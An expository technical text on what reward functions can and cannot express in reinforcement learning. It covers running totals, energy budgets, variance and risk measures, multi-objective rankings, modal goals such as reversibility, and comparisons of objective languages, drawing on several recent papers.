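By the minimal-memory theorem, a robot with an energy budget needs to remember its exact total only until it exceeds the budget. After that, it stays over budget, and each further joule adds 1 to the number of joules over budget, whatever the total. If the robot uses whole joules, ten memory values are enough for a budget of 8, one for each total from 0 to 8 and one for all higher totals. The square of the energy has no such cut-off, so each total with which the robot can reach a state needs its own value.

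The policy also needs the total. Suppose the first leg uses 2 or 5 joules with equal probability, whatever the robot does. On the second leg, a steady route always uses 5 joules, while a shortcut uses 3 joules with probability 0.7 and 8 joules otherwise.

| Energy so far | Chance of exceeding 8 J, steady route | Chance of exceeding 8 J, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 J | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 J | 1 | 0.3 |

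A robot that tracks the total energy it has used takes the steady route after using 2 joules and the shortcut after using 5, and exceeds the budget on 15% of runs. A robot that doesn't track the total does best by always taking the shortcut, which exceeds the budget on 30% of runs.

Exponential functions are an exception. Suppose the penalty for a run that uses $E$ joules is $2^E - 1$. Energy already used multiplies the penalty for everything that follows, so each step can be given a reward and a multiplier, which is the form the memorylessness axiom allows. A near route has a penalty of 3 and a multiplier of 4, and a detour has 31 and 32. Near-near then totals 3 + 4 × 3 = 15, which is $2^4 - 1$, and near-detour totals 3 + 4 × 31 = 127, which is $2^7 - 1$. The robot can choose well at the doorway without knowing how much energy it has used. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem,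 which allows only one fixed discount, because the multipliers here differ between routes.

In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study agents that imitate an expert's attitude to risk as well as the expert's average result. For any policy, however much history it uses, they construct one that sees only the state, the time and the running total of rewards, yet produces exactly the same distribution of final totals. For each combination of state, time and total, the new policy takes each action as often as the original does on average. A policy that doesn't see the total can fail to match the distribution even in three steps.

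In the worst case, every path has a different running total, so there can be a huge number of totals to track. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each step's reward, which lies between 0 and 1, to a multiple of some small number $\theta$. Over $H$ steps this leaves roughly $H/\theta$ totals. The distribution of rounded totals differs from the original by at most $H\theta$, measured as the average distance outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. With 100 steps and $\theta = 0.01$, there are about 10,000 totals and the error is at most 1. Rounding requires more care when there is a sharp budget, since even a small shift can push many runs across the limit.

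### Goals about many runs at once

On the second leg alone, the near route uses 2 joules and the detour uses 5. A robot that always takes the same route has zero variance in its energy use. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its route uses 3.5 joules on average, with a variance of 2.25.

Suppose the expected value of a path score $F$ equaled the variance. Then $F$ would have to be 0 on both the near route and the detour, so its average under the coin toss would also be 0, not 2.25. This holds even if $F$ depends on everything that happened on the run, so memory doesn't help. A path score can't even rank these three policies by variance, because the coin toss's average score always lies between the scores of the two routes and so can't be worse than both.

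A required success rate causes the same difficulty. Subramani and colleagues give an example with two paths, $A$ and $B$, in which the designer accepts any policy that produces $A$ on at least half of runs and has no further preferences. A coin toss should then tie with always producing $A$, which requires

$$F(A) = \tfrac12 F(A) + \tfrac12 F(B)$$

and therefore $F(A) = F(B)$. But always producing $A$ should beat always producing $B$, so $F(A)$ must also be greater than $F(B)$. By the same argument, a running total can enforce a budget on each run, but no path score captures the goal "stay within budget on at least 95% of runs, and beyond that it doesn't matter". Such goals violate the independence axiom.

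Designers with several objectives often want to rank policies by some function of the expected totals. Let $J_1, \dots, J_k$ be a policy's expected totals under rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$ with a common discount. Skalse and Abate prove that if any per-step reward produces the desired ranking, then so does a weighted sum

$$R = w_1 R_1 + \dots + w_k R_k$$

In outline, policies with the same expected totals $J_1, \dots, J_k$ must tie under the new reward. Each expected total is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. A linear function that stays the same whenever $J_1, \dots, J_k$ do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

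Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out:

- giving one reward strict priority over another
- maximising the worse of two expected totals
- counting how many expected totals reach their targets
- maximising one expected total once another has reached its minimum

The second objective, for example, reduces to a single reward if one expected total is never higher than the other. It also reduces to one if one reward is twice the other, even if the totals can be positive or negative. Skalse and Abate's list of exceptions omits this latter case.

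As an intuition for these results, Skalse and Abate suggest that the best next action may depend on the rewards the agent has already received. That is true when the goal is to maximise the smaller total within each run, where keeping a running total for each reward solves the problem, but not when the goal is to maximise the smaller of two expected totals. Lazzati and Metelli note that for every policy there is a memoryless one, possibly with a clock, that takes each action in each state just as often and so has the same expected totals. The agent may need to randomise, though. If one action gives 1 to the first group of passengers and another gives 1 to the second, either action alone leaves one group with an expected total of 0, while choosing by coin toss gives each group an expected total of 0.5.

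### Searching over targets

A path score can't express variance, but a running total can help the robot reduce it. Suppose the first leg uses 2 or 5 joules at random. A robot that sees the total can take the detour after 2 joules and the near route after 5, so every run uses 7 joules and the variance is 0. Without the total, the variance is at least 2.25.

A designer can find such a policy by fixing a target $c$ and penalising $(E - c)^2$, where $E$ is the energy used on the run. This is a curved function of one run's total, so the running total repairs it. For any policy,

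$$\text{Var}(E) = \min_c \; \mathbb{E}\big[(E - c)^2\big]$$

because the minimum is at the policy's own mean. The designer can therefore train one policy for each of several targets and keep the one with the lowest variance. A target of 7 leads to the policy above. But no single target ranks all policies by variance: with a target of 7, a policy that always uses 4 joules has a penalty of 9, although its variance is 0.

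Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, define several common measures of risk as functions of the distribution of totals over runs. One is the *conditional value at risk*, the average result on the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. For energy, where high totals are bad, their definition becomes

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, E - \eta)\big] \Big\}$$

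For a fixed threshold $\eta$, this is again a budget problem, so the designer can search over thresholds in the same way. Another of their measures, *entropic risk*, is the logarithm of an expected exponential, divided by a constant. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order, so the designer can rank policies by this measure using only the exponential path score, without a search.

For smooth functions of several expected totals, Skalse and Abate propose adjusting the policy directly in the direction that increases the function. The minimum has a sharp corner where the totals are equal, so they replace it with a weighted average that favours the lower totals:

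$$\frac{\sum_i J_i\, e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}$$

For expected totals of 2 and 4, this is 2.24 when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches 2 as $\alpha$ grows. They sketch this method but do not test it.

### Goals about what the agent could have done

Suppose two buildings have the same rooms, but in one of them the storeroom door locks behind a robot that walks through it. In each building, the robot walks from the start through the storeroom to the exit. The two paths are identical, but the robot loses the ability to return only in the building with the lock. Any score computed from the path is therefore the same for both runs, even if it uses a complete record of the past.

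Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward $R^\Diamond(s, a, \tau)$ depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities $\tau$. In any one environment, $\tau$ is fixed, so an ordinary per-step reward can replace the modal one. In the building with the lock, for example, the designer can penalise entering the storeroom. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on $\tau$ makes no difference to the ranking. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions.

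In a known building, a reward can penalise each step into a room with no way back without using memory. Across unknown buildings, the reward needs a model of the building, which no amount of memory can replace. Skalse and Abate object that listing the safe rooms by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to learn in unfamiliar environments. If the designer has a map, though, a search backwards from the start finds every room from which the robot can return.

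Modal goals can make behaviour more robust. A robot trained to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger has a margin of safety if its simulator underestimated the risk. Skalse and Abate also connect these goals to research on side effects. A robot that breaks a vase, unlike one that only brushes against it, can no longer return the room to its earlier condition.

One proposed way to learn modal goals from experience is to have the agent also learn an auxiliary task. For "always be able to return", this task gives a reward of 1 for entering the start state and has a discount close to 1. Its optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is 0 exactly when the agent cannot return from $s$. The designer then multiplies the ordinary reward by $\tanh V^*(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. This factor lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the agent can't return from $s'$.

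This formula is dangerous if ordinary rewards can be negative. A robot penalized 1 per step could escape all further penalties by locking itself in the storeroom. Subtracting a separate penalty for becoming unable to return avoids this.

To express "stay away from danger", Skalse and Abate subtract the value of an auxiliary task that gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state. With their example discount of 0.7, and if the run ends when the agent enters an unsafe state, the penalty is 1 in a state one step from danger and 0.24 in a state five steps away.

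They did not implement this method either. They warn that an agent focused on the main task may explore too little to learn the auxiliary values. A physical robot may also have to get stuck behind a door to learn that the door locks.

### No single language covers every goal

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of memoryless policies each can express, covering all 289 ordered pairs. Five of the more practical ones are incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express a ranking that the other can't.

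| Language | How it scores a policy | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | expected discounted rewards, with finite memory | never enter the storeroom, on endless runs |
| Temporal logic | probability that a formula is true | a strict ranking of three certain outcomes |
| Limit average | average reward per step in the long run | a preference between two routes into the same endless loop |
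| Regularised objective | discounted rewards plus a term for the action probabilities in each state | use each action in exactly one of two states |
| Nonlinear function of the expected return | $f(J)$ for any function $f$ | take all three available actions at some point |

To see why the last row holds, suppose three actions in a single state have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Always taking the middle action and choosing among all three uniformly at random both give an average reward of 1 per step. The two policies therefore have the same expected return, and no function of expected return can rank the second higher. Temporal logic can, because the formula "each of the three actions is eventually taken" is false on every run of the first policy and true with probability 1 under the second.

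Subramani and colleagues prove that applying a nonlinear function to each path's return before averaging can express any path score. The designer chooses rewards that give every path a different return, for example by recording each step in its own digits of the total. The function then identifies the path from its return and assigns the score. The running total records the entire past, which requires unlimited numerical precision.

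The comparison changes when policies may use memory. Suppose one robot in the two-leg building tosses a coin once and takes the same kind of route on both legs, while another tosses a coin on each leg. Both take each route half the time, so any objective based only on how often a policy takes each action gives them the same score. But the first disturbs the vase on 50% of runs and the second on 75%, and a reward machine can score them differently. Subramani and colleagues point out that their impossibility results still hold for policies with memory, but some of their other results do not.

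### Where finite memory fails on endless paths

In Subramani and colleagues' example for the first row of the table, a robot starts in a hall. At each step it can stay there or enter a storeroom it can never leave. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it enters at each step. The goal is never to enter.

1. If $\alpha = 0$, the robot stays in the hall forever and always meets the goal.
2. If $\alpha > 0$, the probability of still being in the hall after $t$ steps is $(1-\alpha)^t$, which shrinks to 0. However small $\alpha$ is, the robot is certain to enter eventually, so all these policies should tie, below the policy with $\alpha = 0$.
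3. A finite reward machine in a finite environment has only finitely many different rewards, so none exceeds some limit $c$ in size. If the robot first enters at step $t$, the discounted return can differ from that of staying forever by at most $2c\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$.
4. When $\alpha$ is tiny, the robot almost always enters so late that this difference is negligible. The expected return therefore approaches the return for $\alpha = 0$ as $\alpha$ shrinks.
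5. If all policies with $\alpha > 0$ tie, their common return must equal that limit. The policy with $\alpha = 0$ then ties with them too, which contradicts the goal.

For example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it begins in the hall, with a discount of 0.99. Staying there forever gives a return of 100. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the storeroom at each step, its expected return is 99.99, even though it is certain to end up there.

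This failure comes from the discount, not from missing information about the past, since the state already shows whether the robot is in the storeroom. Without a discount, a single penalty of 1 on entering scores every path exactly. Cancelling the discount, as for energy, would require a clock that counts forever, which no finite machine has. If runs have a fixed time limit, a finite clock is enough.

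Some goals on endless paths can't be written as sums of undiscounted per-step rewards, even if each reward can depend on the entire past. Suppose the score is 1 if a robot visits its charger infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and the robot can always choose whether to visit. Suppose also that such rewards add up to this score on every path. The robot can keep visiting the charger until its running total exceeds 2/3, which must happen eventually because the total would approach 1 if the visits continued forever. It can then stay away until the total falls below 1/3, which must happen because the total would approach 0 if it never returned. If the robot repeats these two stages forever, it visits the charger infinitely often, so its total should approach 1, but the total keeps falling below 1/3.

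In temporal logic, the goal "always eventually at the charger" requires a robot to return to its charger infinitely often. A designer who needs a sum of rewards can instead require a visit at least once every 100 steps, with a single penalty the first time the robot misses the deadline. The only memory this needs is a counter up to 100 and one bit to record whether the penalty has been given.
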